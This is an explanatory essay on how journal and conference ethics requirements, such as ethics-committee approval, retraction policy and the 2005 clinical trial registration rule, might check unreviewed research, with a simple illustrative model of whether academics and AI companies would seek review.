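# Journal and conference ethics requirements as a check on unreviewed research across borders

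## What journals and conferences require before they publish

Researchers who plan to experiment on people, or to study them closely, normally must first submit their plan to an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB). The committee reads the protocol, weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. It can approve the study, ask for changes or reject it. When the researchers later submit their results to a journal or conference, the editors provide a second check by asking whether a committee approved the study, and they can refuse the paper if none did.

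Publication gatekeeping is the power of a journal or conference to refuse or withdraw work that breaks its rules. By the time an editor sees a study, which may be years after the research began, the participants have already taken the drug or handed over their data, so a refusal comes too late to protect them. It can only deny the researchers credit and perhaps discourage the next team from skipping ethics committee review. Machine learning conferences have adopted a version of gatekeeping, which raises the question of whether it could restrain the companies that train the most capable AI models.

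### Where the rule comes from

The rule dates from October 1975, when the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, revised its principles for research on people at a meeting in Tokyo. The Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 1975* (1975) states that researchers should send the protocol of each experiment to an independent committee "for consideration, comment and guidance". Reports of experiments that depart from the Declaration's principles "should not be accepted for publication". Under this wording, the committee could comment on an experiment but not veto it. Refusal to publish is the only penalty in the text, because the drafters described their standards as only a guide to physicians and left legal responsibility to each country.

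The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration several times since then, but the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) still contains the clause, nearly word for word. The current text also covers research on identifiable human material and data, which matters in fields such as genetics, where researchers may never meet the people whose samples they study.

The Declaration of Helsinki, written by doctors, does not bind editors, but many medical journals adopt the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors. Under the ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, investigators should follow the 2024 version of the declaration in planning, conducting and reporting their work. Authors should seek approval from an independent local, regional or national review body, and be ready to show the documents if an editor asks. The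 1975 version of the declaration called for a committee's comment rather than its approval. The ICMJE often revises its recommendations. It announced a revision of this section in January 2024, before the latest version of the declaration existed (ICMJE, 2024), and has since updated its guidance on misconduct and trial registration (ICMJE, 2026).

When a paper does not meet a journal's ethics requirements, editors can turn to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. It publishes guidance and runs a Forum where editors bring anonymised cases for advice. Much of that advice has to account for differences in national law. COPE warns editors that some countries require ethics approval for every study and others do not, so a journal may reject an honest paper because somebody misunderstood the local law. It advises editors to clarify the law with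 the authors.

### How closely editors look

The lightest check is an attestation, the author's own statement that a committee approved the work. Cambridge University Press's *Research Publishing Ethics Guidelines for Journals* describes a fairly demanding version, in which authors submitting a paper give the committee's name, the approval number and the types of consent they obtained. Even with an approval number, the editor has only the author's word unless somebody contacts the committee.

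Editors can also demand the documents. ICMJE leaves this to the editor's discretion, and in practice suspicion may prompt it. In COPE's 2021 flowchart for editors, *Suspected ethical problem in a submitted manuscript*, the editor asks for evidence of committee approval or a copy of the consent documents only after a reviewer or editor raises a concern. An approval letter lets the editor compare dates and check whether the committee approved this study or a different one, but the letter could still be forged.

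The most demanding check is for editors to judge the ethics themselves. The ICMJE wording allows them to decide whether the researchers behaved properly even when a committee has approved the work. If it is doubtful that the research complied with the Declaration of Helsinki, authors must explain their reasoning and show that the committee explicitly approved the doubtful parts. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Computing Research Association, quotes the guidelines of the USENIX Security conference, whose organisers do not expect an IRB to understand security research well. Authors there must therefore think about ethics themselves even if they have IRB approval, and the programme committee may still object.

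Judging a study's ethics afresh takes expertise and time, and editors and reviewers are often volunteers. The written rules allow all three levels of scrutiny but require very little beyond the attestation, so the protection they give depends on how often editors or reviewers go beyond it.

### What editors can do to an author

Rejection is the obvious sanction before publication, but it is weak on its own because the authors might submit to another journal. When a study had needed approval and lacked it, the COPE Forum advised the editor to reject the paper and also raise the matter with the author's institution or ethics committee. A report to the employer still applies if the author submits elsewhere.

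In the 2021 flowchart, the editor first asks the author for details. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the editor suspends review and forwards the concern to the author's employer or whoever oversees research there. If the institution does not respond, the editor writes again every three to six months. If that also fails, the editor can refer the case to an outside authority, such as the body that registers doctors.

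After publication, editors can issue a public expression of concern to warn readers that a paper is in doubt. Under COPE's 2025 guidance, they should do so when concerns are substantial and credible but there is too little evidence for a decision, or when an investigation will take several months (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). The notice can remain as the final outcome.

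A retraction formally withdraws a paper. *Retractions* (Wager, Barbour and colleagues, 2009), COPE's early guidance, listed unethical research as a ground for retraction, separate from unreliable findings, and COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) kept that ground. A journal can therefore retract a paper even if its data are accurate. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, retracted articles stay public, with a clear label on every version and a link to the retraction notice.

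The usual complaint about retractions has been that they take too long. Under the 2025 guidance, editors should not delay a retraction because authors or institutions are slow to cooperate, or because an institutional investigation is still running. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland whose work has led to many retractions, welcomed the change but told Retraction Watch that the advice on timing was still too vague, since a notice can take many months to appear after the decision.

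Nobody has comparable power over the journals. Elizabeth Wager, then chair of COPE, acknowledged to Corbyn in *Research intelligence* that COPE could only eject a member that ignored its code. ICMJE had even less power over the journals that claimed to follow its recommendations. It listed them on its website until April 2025, when it stopped because many did not follow the recommendations and it could not verify the list (ICMJE, 2025).

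### Why the check crosses borders

An ethics committee has authority over its own institution or, at most, its own country. Journals and conferences have no legal authority over authors, but they can hold researchers in every country to the same condition without a treaty, because researchers everywhere want to publish in the same few venues. Medical editors did this in 2005, when they made advance registration of clinical trials a condition of publication.

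The COPE Forum discussed a case in which a journal had received two similar studies, neither with ethics approval. Country A's law required approval for any research, even work on bacteria, while country B's, according to the authors, did not. The Forum thought that editors could not be expected to know every country's rules, and suggested applying the standards of either the place where the research was done or the journal's own country. It advised the editor to find out whether the paper from A had really needed approval, and to ask for proof that the paper from B was exempt, such as a letter from an ethics committee. The journal's board then adopted a stricter policy, which requires authors from all countries to supply either an approval or a committee's confirmation that the study needs none, even if their own government requires neither.

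The requirement for ethics committee approval has also spread from journal to journal. In *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China*, Bramstedt and Xu (2019) read the author instructions of 11 Chinese journals that had published work by authors implicated in an investigation of unethical organ donation. They had found the requirement at two of the journals in 2008, when they could not obtain one journal's instructions, and found it at ten by December 2018. At least two of the journals that added the rule had their 2018 instructions on the website of Springer, the international publisher, which suggests one way the rule spread. These findings are evidence about rules, not conduct, and Bramstedt and Xu themselves ask whether the journals enforce them.

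In machine learning, the few venues that matter are mostly conferences. Computer scientists submit full papers to conferences, peer reviewers accept or reject them, and the proceedings are the permanent record. In many other sciences, researchers give conference talks about work that will later appear in a journal. Large annual meetings such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) publish much of machine learning's best-known work. Employers count those papers when they hire and promote, so a conference, like a journal, can withhold a publication that would help a researcher's career.

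Conference requirements are looser than those of medical journals. Cranor and colleagues recommend requiring authors who have access to an IRB or similar committee to use it for any study that qualifies, and to document the result. Where no committee exists, they suggest that authors invite someone outside the project to question them. The 2023 NeurIPS code, which they quote, lets authors without a formal process use an informal one, such as review by their peers or an internal ethics review. The ICMJE describes the reviewing body as "independent", so a company laboratory that has its own staff review a study could satisfy the NeurIPS wording but not the ICMJE's. Authors can also post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has approved, and Cranor and colleagues concede that preprint archives provide less oversight than conferences and journals.

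### Four ways research goes unreviewed

Some researchers never seek ethics approval. In one COPE case, a university's office for human subjects ruled that researchers who had already published their article should have sought approval before starting. The office only gave them a formal reprimand, while the journal prepared a retraction notice. Editors disagree about whether later approval can make up for the omission. When authors applied to an IRB but started their study before it answered, the COPE Forum backed the journal's rejection and stated that there is "no right of retrospective approval". In another case, about a low-risk study whose respondents had all agreed to take part, most of the Forum favoured getting approval afterwards, but left the decision to the editor. Allowing this is humane in a small case, but as a general policy it would remove much of the reason to seek approval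 beforehand.

Claims of ethics approval can also be false. An anonymous colleague told the editors of one journal that the ethics committee named in a paper did not exist at the authors' institution. The authors later claimed approval from another institution, to which none of them seemed to belong. The COPE Forum advised that the journal could issue an expression of concern. An attestation would not have exposed the problem, which the journal discovered only because a colleague reported it.

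When research crosses institutions or borders, several ethics committees could review it, and approval may come from a real committee that is the wrong one. Authors may pick the committee that is easiest to satisfy, or may not know which has authority. In a case before the COPE Council, an author's own institution had neither known of the research nor approved it, but the institution where the work took place had approved both the ethics and the consent. The journal proposed a correction instead of a retraction because the approval from the research site was genuine.

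Finally, the rules may require no review. British policy exempts audits of medical services and public health surveillance from ethics committee review. COPE's *Fair play for "researchers"*, a discussion paper prompted by the UK's Health Research Authority, warns that people who follow this policy may later meet an editor who disagrees with it. Most AI training also requires no review. The NeurIPS code directs authors to an ethics committee when the researchers, or a technical system, interact directly with human participants. Training a model on existing text involves no such interaction, so there is usually no study for a committee to approve, even if the model has large consequences. Cranor and colleagues propose that conferences ask about consent when authors reuse old data, and observe that review boards often lack expertise in the risks of large data sets.

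### Bad conduct and dangerous content

All of these rules concern how researchers did the work. Editors also sometimes hold back a paper because its content could help someone cause harm. The organisers of USENIX Security ask authors to address both the harm of carrying out the research and the harm of publishing it. A committee may have approved every step of a study whose results would help an attacker, while a study that abused its participants may report harmless results.

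The remedies also differ. When a paper reveals a new software flaw, publication is usually delayed. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another conference that Cranor and colleagues cite, considers it ethical for authors to tell the affected companies 45 to 90 days before publication, so that they have time to repair the flaw. The authors then publish and receive full credit. Delay does not remedy unethical conduct, and refusing a paper on those grounds is meant to deny its authors that credit. Retraction may shame authors, but it does not contain a dangerous method, because the paper stays online with a label. Occasionally an editor needs both to retract a paper and to restrict what it reveals. In the COPE case that ended in a reprimand, the article also exposed its participants' identities, so the journal expected to have to black out part of the text as well as retract the article.

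## Why refusing to publish might deter, and the arguments against it

In 1966 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher published "Ethics and Clinical Research", which criticised many studies that had appeared in scientific journals. The review article *Evolution of informed consent in research* recounts that Beecher regarded informed consent as the most important part of research ethics and wanted journals not to publish results from unethically obtained data. Franz Ingelfinger, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained in *The Unethical in Medical Ethics* (1975) that Beecher would refuse such data even if they were valuable, and that his own journal had tried to follow this advice. Other editors also wanted to discourage questionable experiments but preferred to publish every scientifically valid report, with an editorial pointing out the ethical problem.

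### Removing the reward

If editors refuse studies that had no ethics review, researchers who skip it risk doing the work for little credit. That risk will change their behaviour only if they care about publishing, know the rule before the study starts, and cannot get the same credit elsewhere, and if an editor is reasonably likely to notice the missing review. These conditions might all hold at a university hospital and all fail at a company.

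Many editors believe that refusing to publish deters authors. Angelski, Fernandez and colleagues (2012), in *The publication of ethically uncertain research*, surveyed the chief editors of 103 English-language medical journals in late 2007. Of the 34 who answered, 27 agreed that they would refuse ethically uncertain research to deter authors from submitting it. Deterring submissions is a narrower aim than deterring the research itself, since authors can stop sending such work to a journal and still carry it out. The survey also recorded opinions rather than effects, and two thirds of the editors did not take part.

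The answers suggest that enforcement was patchy even among editors who cared enough to reply. Only 13 of the 34 said their journals told reviewers to recommend rejection on ethical grounds. Half said they would probably notify the author's institution or funder if ethics approval was missing, while 68% would do so over duplicate publication.

Some writers want refusal to publish to be one part of a larger punishment. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for ruining the career of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, for a long time, with colleagues shunning him and journals refusing to publish his work. The threat of such punishment may well deter others, but journals would impose only part of it.

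Campaigners also claim that refusing to publish has influenced a whole country. Surgeons in China have long faced accusations of transplanting organs from executed prisoners, and major journals have turned away Chinese transplant researchers. *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, an article that supports the campaign group, says that this embargo, other sanctions and dialogue have substantially helped to move China in the right direction. However, the same passage also lists parliamentary resolutions in Europe and new transplant laws in Israel and Spain, and gives no way to separate the journals' contribution from the rest.

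Publication may also not be the main reward in this field. Caplan (2020), in *The ethics of the unmentionable*, cited an estimate of over 30,000 transplants a year in China and described an active market among foreign patients, who presumably pay whether or not the surgeons publish.

### Complicity in abuses that continue

Caplan was commenting on *Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research* (Higgins, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), which set off an exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The article accepts that people may sometimes have compelling reasons to use unethical research. It argues that these reasons fail while the abuse continues, and that anyone who uses the findings during that time shows too little respect for the victims, weakens efforts to deter the practice and becomes complicit in the harm.

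Higgins and colleagues want journals to reject such work and retract what they have already published, and they want readers not to use what remains. If a paper stays in circulation, its authors keep collecting citations, which are a reward, and doctors and policymakers may go on relying on it.

In *Clamping down on unethical research*, a blog post about the article, Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues (2020) called on editors and publishers to stop publishing Chinese research into solid organ transplants immediately. They argued that nobody could currently verify that any of this research used only organs from volunteers. They relied on the China Tribunal, an inquiry chaired by the barrister Sir Geoffrey Nice, which had found evidence of substantial and continuing forced organ harvesting. Two of the authors disclosed positions in a group that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, which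 is a reason to check their factual claims against other sources but does not weaken the logic of their argument.

In *Should unethical research be retracted?* (Bülow, 2020), the philosopher William Bülow treats publication as the last stage of research, so a publisher that prints an unethical study has helped the researchers complete it. If knowingly helping someone complete a wrong makes the helper partly responsible, an editor who knows about the abuse should refuse to publish. But it is doubtful that publication is part of the wrong, because the participants were harmed before any editor saw the manuscript. Higgins and colleagues answer this objection for practices that continue, where accepting a paper may encourage future operations. Their answer is much weaker for a single study that ended years ago.

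Not everyone accepts that data from unethical experiments become usable with time. In *The echo of Nuremberg*, Post (1991) argued against using data from Nazi concentration camp experiments and considered the question from the perspective of the victims' rights. Refusing the data can no longer deter the Nazi doctors, but if the objection rests on what is owed to their victims, it still applies.

An editor might refuse to publish a study to avoid complicity in an abuse, even if they expect the refusal to change nothing. This argument for refusing would still hold if researchers ignored refusals, so it can't show that refusing deters them.

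The complicity and deterrence arguments also cover different studies. Complicity requires a serious wrong, so an editor who publishes a harmless questionnaire study that did not go through ethics review bears very little guilt. The deterrence argument still applies to that study, because the rule is meant to make researchers seek review before anyone knows whether the work is harmless.

### Refusal as a signal

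Journals might also influence researchers by showing them what the profession will not tolerate. Bülow considers this argument alongside the one about complicity and finds a strong case for retracting seriously unethical papers. He gives little weight to the idea that publishing such work is wrong in itself. Higgins and colleagues similarly argue that a journal implicitly condones an unethical paper by leaving it in place.

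A signal works only if other researchers see it and understand the reason for it. Ordinary rejection is a weak signal because usually only the authors, the editor and a few reviewers know about it. A retraction is public, and Bülow recommends explaining in the notice how, and to what extent, the research was unethical. He would leave only the abstract online, which goes further than the ICMJE's practice of keeping the labelled article public. A written policy could also warn researchers before they start a study, but Bülow and three co-authors found in *Why unethical papers should be retracted* (2020) that many journals had no explicit policy on unethical research.

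Angelski and colleagues mention the objection that refusing to publish unethical studies may lead readers to conclude that nobody is doing them. Publishing with a critical editorial would avoid this, but the authors would still get their paper. Only one of the 34 editors surveyed generally took that approach, although 11 agreed that they would publish some work because its ethics were grey and deserved discussion.

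Ingelfinger also questioned whether editors are fit to accuse their colleagues. He admitted a personal stake, since the British doctor Maurice Pappworth had named him in *Human Guinea Pigs* (1967), which condemned some 200 research projects. Ingelfinger thought that most doubtful cases were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and that a critic could condemn a procedure that later proved useful. Pappworth had attacked coronary angiography, a way of imaging the heart's arteries, because he believed doctors could do little about the disease it revealed. Ingelfinger's objection is strong when editors judge a study's ethics themselves, but weaker when they only check whether a competent committee reviewed it beforehand, since that is usually a factual question.

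### Lost knowledge and the patients who need it

The main reply to Higgins and colleagues was that refusing to publish could harm other people. In *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?*, Goldstein and Peterson (2020) agreed that taking organs from prisoners without consent is a crime against humanity, but they questioned a ban on publication. If journals refuse valid and socially valuable results, other teams may repeat the research and expose new participants to risk to obtain data that already exist.

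Rogers, Higgins and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to unethical research*, conceded the intuitive appeal of the objection that refusing to publish a finished study could lead to it being repeated. Research ethics normally requires that people face risks only for new and valuable knowledge, and repeating the study seems to break that rule. They replied that the objection relies heavily on the assumption that the original data are valid and valuable.

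In the survey by Angelski and colleagues, 62% of editors said that if research was unethical, they would also suspect the science. Bülow seems right to be more cautious. He thinks ethical misconduct is a good reason to investigate a paper's validity but not, by itself, a reason to retract it. A missing approval does not make a blood test wrong, but authors who lied about consent have given readers grounds to doubt their other statements.

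Checking the data may require publishing them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* once opposed publishing the Nazi experiments, arguing that nobody could trust them. In *Nazi science*, correspondence by Shuster, Greenwald and colleagues, a reader complained that the journal had supported this position by printing a long article containing the data it wanted to ban.

Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, journals should "virtually never" publish data from cruel and inhumane experiments. Publication may be permissible if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other such data exist and people would certainly die without the knowledge. The background reports in the association's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022) add that whoever releases the data should give compelling ethical reasons and pay respect to the victims.

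The AMA and Goldstein and Peterson disagree most clearly about repeating studies. Goldstein and Peterson count a repeat study as a harm that refusal causes. The AMA's code requires researchers to replace tainted data with ethically sound research whenever that would achieve the same ends. The choice depends partly on the risk to participants and on how soon patients need the answer. Repeating a survey poses little risk to volunteers, but repeating a dangerous operation could kill people. A patient who needs the answer this year cannot wait for a new trial. Anyone who objects to refusal on patients' behalf should therefore be able to say which patients would suffer, and why no ethical study could help them soon enough.

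### Releasing the findings without the prestige

Several proposals are meant to preserve the knowledge while still denying the authors their reward. Bülow suggests that, when data from an unethical study could serve an important good, the journal should retract the paper but let other researchers see the data, methods and records they need. The journal might keep these in a digital repository it controls.

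Another suggestion came out of the dispute over He Jiankui's unpublished manuscript, parts of which the gene-editing researcher Kiran Musunuru made public. Musunuru argued in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019) that the facts were still unclear because He had not been transparent. *When the world needs to know* (2020), an editorial in *Nature Biotechnology*, reported that Jeantine Lunshof of the Wyss Institute had suggested publishing such work on Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers, after removing ethically problematic information or obtaining new consent for it. The editors also asked why nobody had simply sent the manuscript to regulators in confidence.

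Confidential disclosure gives the authors the least credit and best protects participants' privacy, but doctors outside the chosen agencies learn nothing. Publication on Retraction Watch reaches everyone, but the authors may still gain notoriety and citations. Bülow's repository falls between the two and suits retractions better than rejections, because a journal has some leverage over authors it has published, while authors it has just rejected have little reason to hand over their records.

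All three options could meet much of the objection about lost knowledge, but none would stop a company from using its own findings in a product.

### Where refused work can go

Refused authors can also try a less demanding journal. Bramstedt and Xu recall that in 2008 many Chinese journals were willing to publish transplant studies without assurances of informed consent or committee review, though this option has since become more limited, at least officially. Authors can still post a preprint or put their data in an open repository.

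Researchers whose paper is refused can still get some credit by publishing in a weaker outlet, which may scrutinize the work less. They could also lose access to foreign reviewers who might have pressed them about consent. Matas (2019), in *Ostracism or engagement in combating unethical medical research*, used the transplant case to ask whether researchers abroad should shun colleagues in that field or keep working with them. Refusal is a mild form of shunning, and editors who refuse everything from a field give up the chance to ask its authors for documents.

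People can also leave research. Ingelfinger predicted that many would-be investigators would go into private practice, where he thought they could "experiment" on patients with fewer constraints than a researcher faces. He was writing about the growing load of ethics rules rather than about refusal by journals.

### A simple model of the choice

The model that follows is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. It treats a researcher as someone who compares the expected value of seeking review with that of skipping it, and ignores conscience and the law. It uses six quantities:

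- *V* is the value of publication.
- *O* is the value the work brings by other routes, such as sales.
- *q* is the chance that somebody finds the missing review and the journal refuses the paper.
- *s* is the share of *V* that a substitute outlet restores after a refusal.
- *r* is the chance that review would stop the project.
- *C* is everything else that review costs, such as delay and paperwork.

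A researcher who seeks review pays *C* in any case. With probability *r* the committee stops the project, which then yields nothing. Otherwise the researcher publishes and collects both *V* and *O*. The expected value of seeking review is therefore:

(1 − *r*)(*O* + *V*) − *C*

A researcher who skips review always collects *O*. This is the model's most important assumption: refusal leaves *O* intact. The researcher also collects all of *V* if nobody notices the missing review, and only *sV* after a refusal. On average, refusal takes away *q*(1 − *s*)*V*, so the expected value of skipping review is:

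*O* + *V* − *q*(1 − *s*)*V*

Skipping pays when the second expression is larger than the first. Subtracting *O* + *V* from both and rearranging gives the condition:

*q*(1 − *s*)*V* < *r*(*O* + *V*) + *C*

The left side is the expected loss from refusal, and the right side is the expected loss from review. Suppose a missing review leads to refusal half the time (*q* = 0.5), other outlets restore a fifth of the lost credit (*s* = 0.2), review stops one project in five (*r* = 0.2), and *C* = 5.

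Suppose publication is worth 100 to an academic and everything else is worth 10. The academic's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 from skipping review and 0.2 × 110 + 5 = 27 from seeking it, so the academic seeks review. For a company, publication might be worth 5 and everything else 1,000. The company's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2 from skipping review and 0.2 × 1,005 + 5 = 206 from seeking it, so the company skips review.

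The table shows what it would take to reverse each decision by changing one input and holding the others fixed.

| Input changed | Academic starts to skip review | Company starts to seek review |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of refusal | below about 0.34 | at no value |
| *s*, share restored elsewhere | above 0.46 | at no value |
| *r*, chance review stops the project | above about 0.32 | at no value |
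| *C*, other costs of review | above 18 | at no value |
| *O*, value by other routes | above 75 | at no value |
| *V*, value of publication | below 35 | above 1,025 |

The academic seeks review, but would stop if editors caught one missing review in four instead of one in two, or if a lesser journal restored half of the lost credit. Editors have little influence on the company's decision. Even if they caught every missing review and no other outlet existed, the company would lose only 5, and publication would have to be worth more than about 256 to the company before it sought review.

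The company might seek review if the assumption about *O* were false, for example if discovery of the missing review also drove away customers or led a regulator to block a product. With the other numbers unchanged, the company would seek review once discovery threatened more than about 41% of *O*. A journal could contribute by making the omission public, but customers or the regulator would impose most of the loss.

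COPE's advice to report serious cases to the author's employer adds a penalty that the model leaves out. The threat of a report could deter an academic when refusal to publish alone would not. It would do little to deter a company scientist whose employer had decided to skip the review.

The model also shows a weakness in the moratorium that Rogers and colleagues proposed. If journals refuse every transplant paper from a country, a surgeon who obtains proper consent and approval loses *V* just like one who does not. Review then burdens the individual surgeon and brings no benefit. A moratorium could still work if surgeons who wanted to publish again together pushed their government or hospitals to reform, and its supporters can also defend it as a way for journals to avoid complicity.

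Refusing to publish is also least effective for the projects that most need review. *r* is higher for dangerous studies because a committee is more likely to reject them than harmless ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the academic would submit a project with a 10% chance of rejection to the committee but would skip review for one with a 40% chance.

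## A before-and-after test: trial registration in 2005

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals stopped considering clinical trials for publication unless the researchers had entered them in a public registry. The rule concerned registration rather than ethics approval, but it carried the same threat of being refused publication. Because the registry was public, anyone could count how many researchers complied.

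### Why editors demanded registration

A clinical trial tests a treatment by assigning some patients to receive it and comparing them with others. If a drug does badly, the company that paid for the trial may leave the results unpublished, and doctors then see only the favourable trials. In September 2004 the editors of the ICMJE's member journals, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that they would require trial registration, an entry in a public database made before the first patient enrolled. The entry shows that the trial exists, though not its result, so outsiders can ask what happened to it.

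The editors required trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 to register by the time enrolment started, and gave trials already under way until 13 September 2005. They knew of only one registry that met their conditions, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine had run since 2000. US law already required sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register a trial, but only if it tested whether a treatment worked against a serious or life-threatening condition and was run under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to study a new drug.

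The editors made concessions where registration might expose commercial plans. They exempted phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug's safety. In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues added in *Update on Trials Registration* that editors would decide case by case on other exploratory trials, because compulsory registration might slow innovation. Two years later, the editors judged the policy a success and extended it to phase 1 trials that began in or after July 2008.

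### What sponsors did

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) compared the registry's contents on 20 May, almost four months before the second deadline of 13 September, and on 11 October, four weeks after it. All three worked for the library that ran the registry. They found that the number of records rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. The number of organisations registering trials almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

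The table leaves out observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | up 13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | up 129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | about 18 times as many |

Many company trials were already in the registry because the law required it, which makes the companies' response look much smaller than the universities'. Company trials outside the FDA application process, which the law did not cover, also increased about 18-fold, from a very small base of 77 to 1,348. By October, all 20 of the largest drug companies by US sales had registered trials.

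Some companies had been registering trials without naming the drug they were testing. In May, 10% of company drug trials were registered with a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead, all of them by Merck, GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Lilly. The law required companies to fill in the drug name field but did not specify how informative the entry had to be, so the registry could do little about it. De Angelis and colleagues warned that the journals would treat such entries as inadequate. By October the share had fallen to 2%. Merck had cut the vague entries among its own trials from 91% to less than 1%, while 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11% of Pfizer's were still vague.

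The threat of refusal may not have been the only reason for these corrections. California Healthline's *Three Pharmaceutical Companies Fail To Provide Data on Clinical Trials* reported that the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had publicly accused Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer of "making a mockery" of the effort. Merck may have been as concerned about the embarrassment as about the risk that journals would refuse its papers.

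### What publication is worth to a drug company

Drug companies are the nearest precedent for AI companies because both earn their money from products rather than papers. A regulator can approve a drug using data that the company submits, so the company can bring it to market without publishing in a journal. But doctors must then choose to prescribe it. In its announcement, the ICMJE pointed out that trials influence patients, doctors, the experts who write treatment guidelines and the people who decide what insurance will cover. A company that cannot publish in a major journal loses one way of persuading them.

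The editors did not estimate what that loss would cost. In the model from the previous section, the loss means that *O*, the value a project brings by other routes, partly depends on publication. A drug company refused publication would then lose some sales as well as prestige, which makes refusal a stronger threat than it is in the model.

Refusing to publish a trial does not deter a company that already wants to hide it. The editors therefore required registration before enrolment, when nobody knows how the trial will turn out. A company that wants to be able to publish its successful trials has to register the ones that later fail as well.

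Registration also burdens a company less than ethics review does. A registry does not judge whether a trial should go ahead, so *r*, the chance that review stops the project, is zero. Even the company in the earlier example would then comply if registration cost it less than 2, its expected loss from refusal. Drug companies' response in 2005 is therefore good evidence that firms will meet a condition of publication that burdens them little, but weak evidence that they would accept one that could block a product.

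Companies were less willing to comply when registration meant disclosing information they considered valuable. The journals wanted each entry to state the trial's primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure, but the registry made this field optional for companies. Companies left it blank in 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239 trials and Merck for 9 of 46, while Pfizer did so for 221 of 224. According to the Associated Press' *Federal registry finds companies improve medicine-trial disclosure*, a Merck spokeswoman said that in most early-stage studies the exact outcome was private information and releasing it would harm the company's competitive position.

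The editors did not consistently enforce this part of their policy. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined 152 trials that ICMJE journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. In 59 of them (39%), the primary outcome field was blank when the trial was first registered, although the information appeared elsewhere in 48 of those entries.

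### How much of the rise the journals caused

Zarin and colleagues concluded that the journals' policy had affected registration. They had no control group of similar trials that the policy did not cover, so their conclusion depends on when the registrations arrived and who made them.

Drug companies were also under pressure for other reasons. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding trial data on its antidepressant Paxil, and California Healthline's *Twelve Medical Journal Editors Announce Plans To Publish Only Registered Trials* reported that the company had agreed to post all its trial results online by the end of 2005. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a study linked it to heart problems. The next month, according to the medical news site MDedge, members of Congress introduced bills that would have fined sponsors up to $10,000 a day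 for failing to register trials, but these did not pass. Industry associations also advised their members to register trials from July 2005, though their choice of month suggests they were responding to the journals.

These pressures probably contributed to the rise among companies, but they do not explain the rest of the pattern well. The scandals were about drug companies, while the steepest overall rise was among universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Registrations also peaked around 13 September, the date the editors had chosen. Before the deadlines, public criticism alone had achieved little. In January 2005 a *Boston Globe* review of several websites found unpublished data for only five drugs (California Healthline, *Clinical Trial Data on Few Prescription Drugs Published by Pharmaceutical Companies*). Publishing results is, however, a bigger concession than registering a trial.

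Some of the growth from abroad may simply have come from foreign sponsors starting to use a registry that had recently opened to them. Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality* that ClinicalTrials.gov started to include international trials only in autumn 2004.

A more serious problem is that the September deadline also applied to trials that had already started. Much of the spike must have been late registrations, which show that sponsors wanted to remain eligible for publication but not that they had changed their practices before enrolling patients. *Trends in global clinical trial registration* (Viergever and Li, 2015) found that registrations worldwide rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 15,752 in 2005, and confirmed that part of the 2005 peak consisted of trials that had begun in earlier years.

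Sponsors kept registering trials after the backlog cleared. By April 2007 ClinicalTrials.gov held over 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week, according to *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007). Congress did not widen the legal duty to register until later that year, so the new law cannot have caused this growth, though sponsors may have expected the change.

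After 2007, the journals' influence is much harder to separate from that of the US law, which requires registration within 21 days of the first patient's enrolment. The journals may also have influenced the law, since Zarin (2016) wrote that the law's registration requirements reflected experience with both the earlier US law and the ICMJE policy.

The journals' influence also varied between countries. Viergever and Li found that registrations rose sharply in North America and Europe in 2005 but more gradually in Asia. In India and Japan, they rose markedly only after local measures to encourage and enforce registration. Many researchers there apparently needed more than the prospect of publishing in a leading Western journal to register their trials.

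### Compliance since then

Checking how many ethics-approved trials were registered shows how many are missing from the registry, which counting registrations cannot do. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* used this method on 347 trials approved in 2016 in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada, and found that only 5.8% were unregistered.

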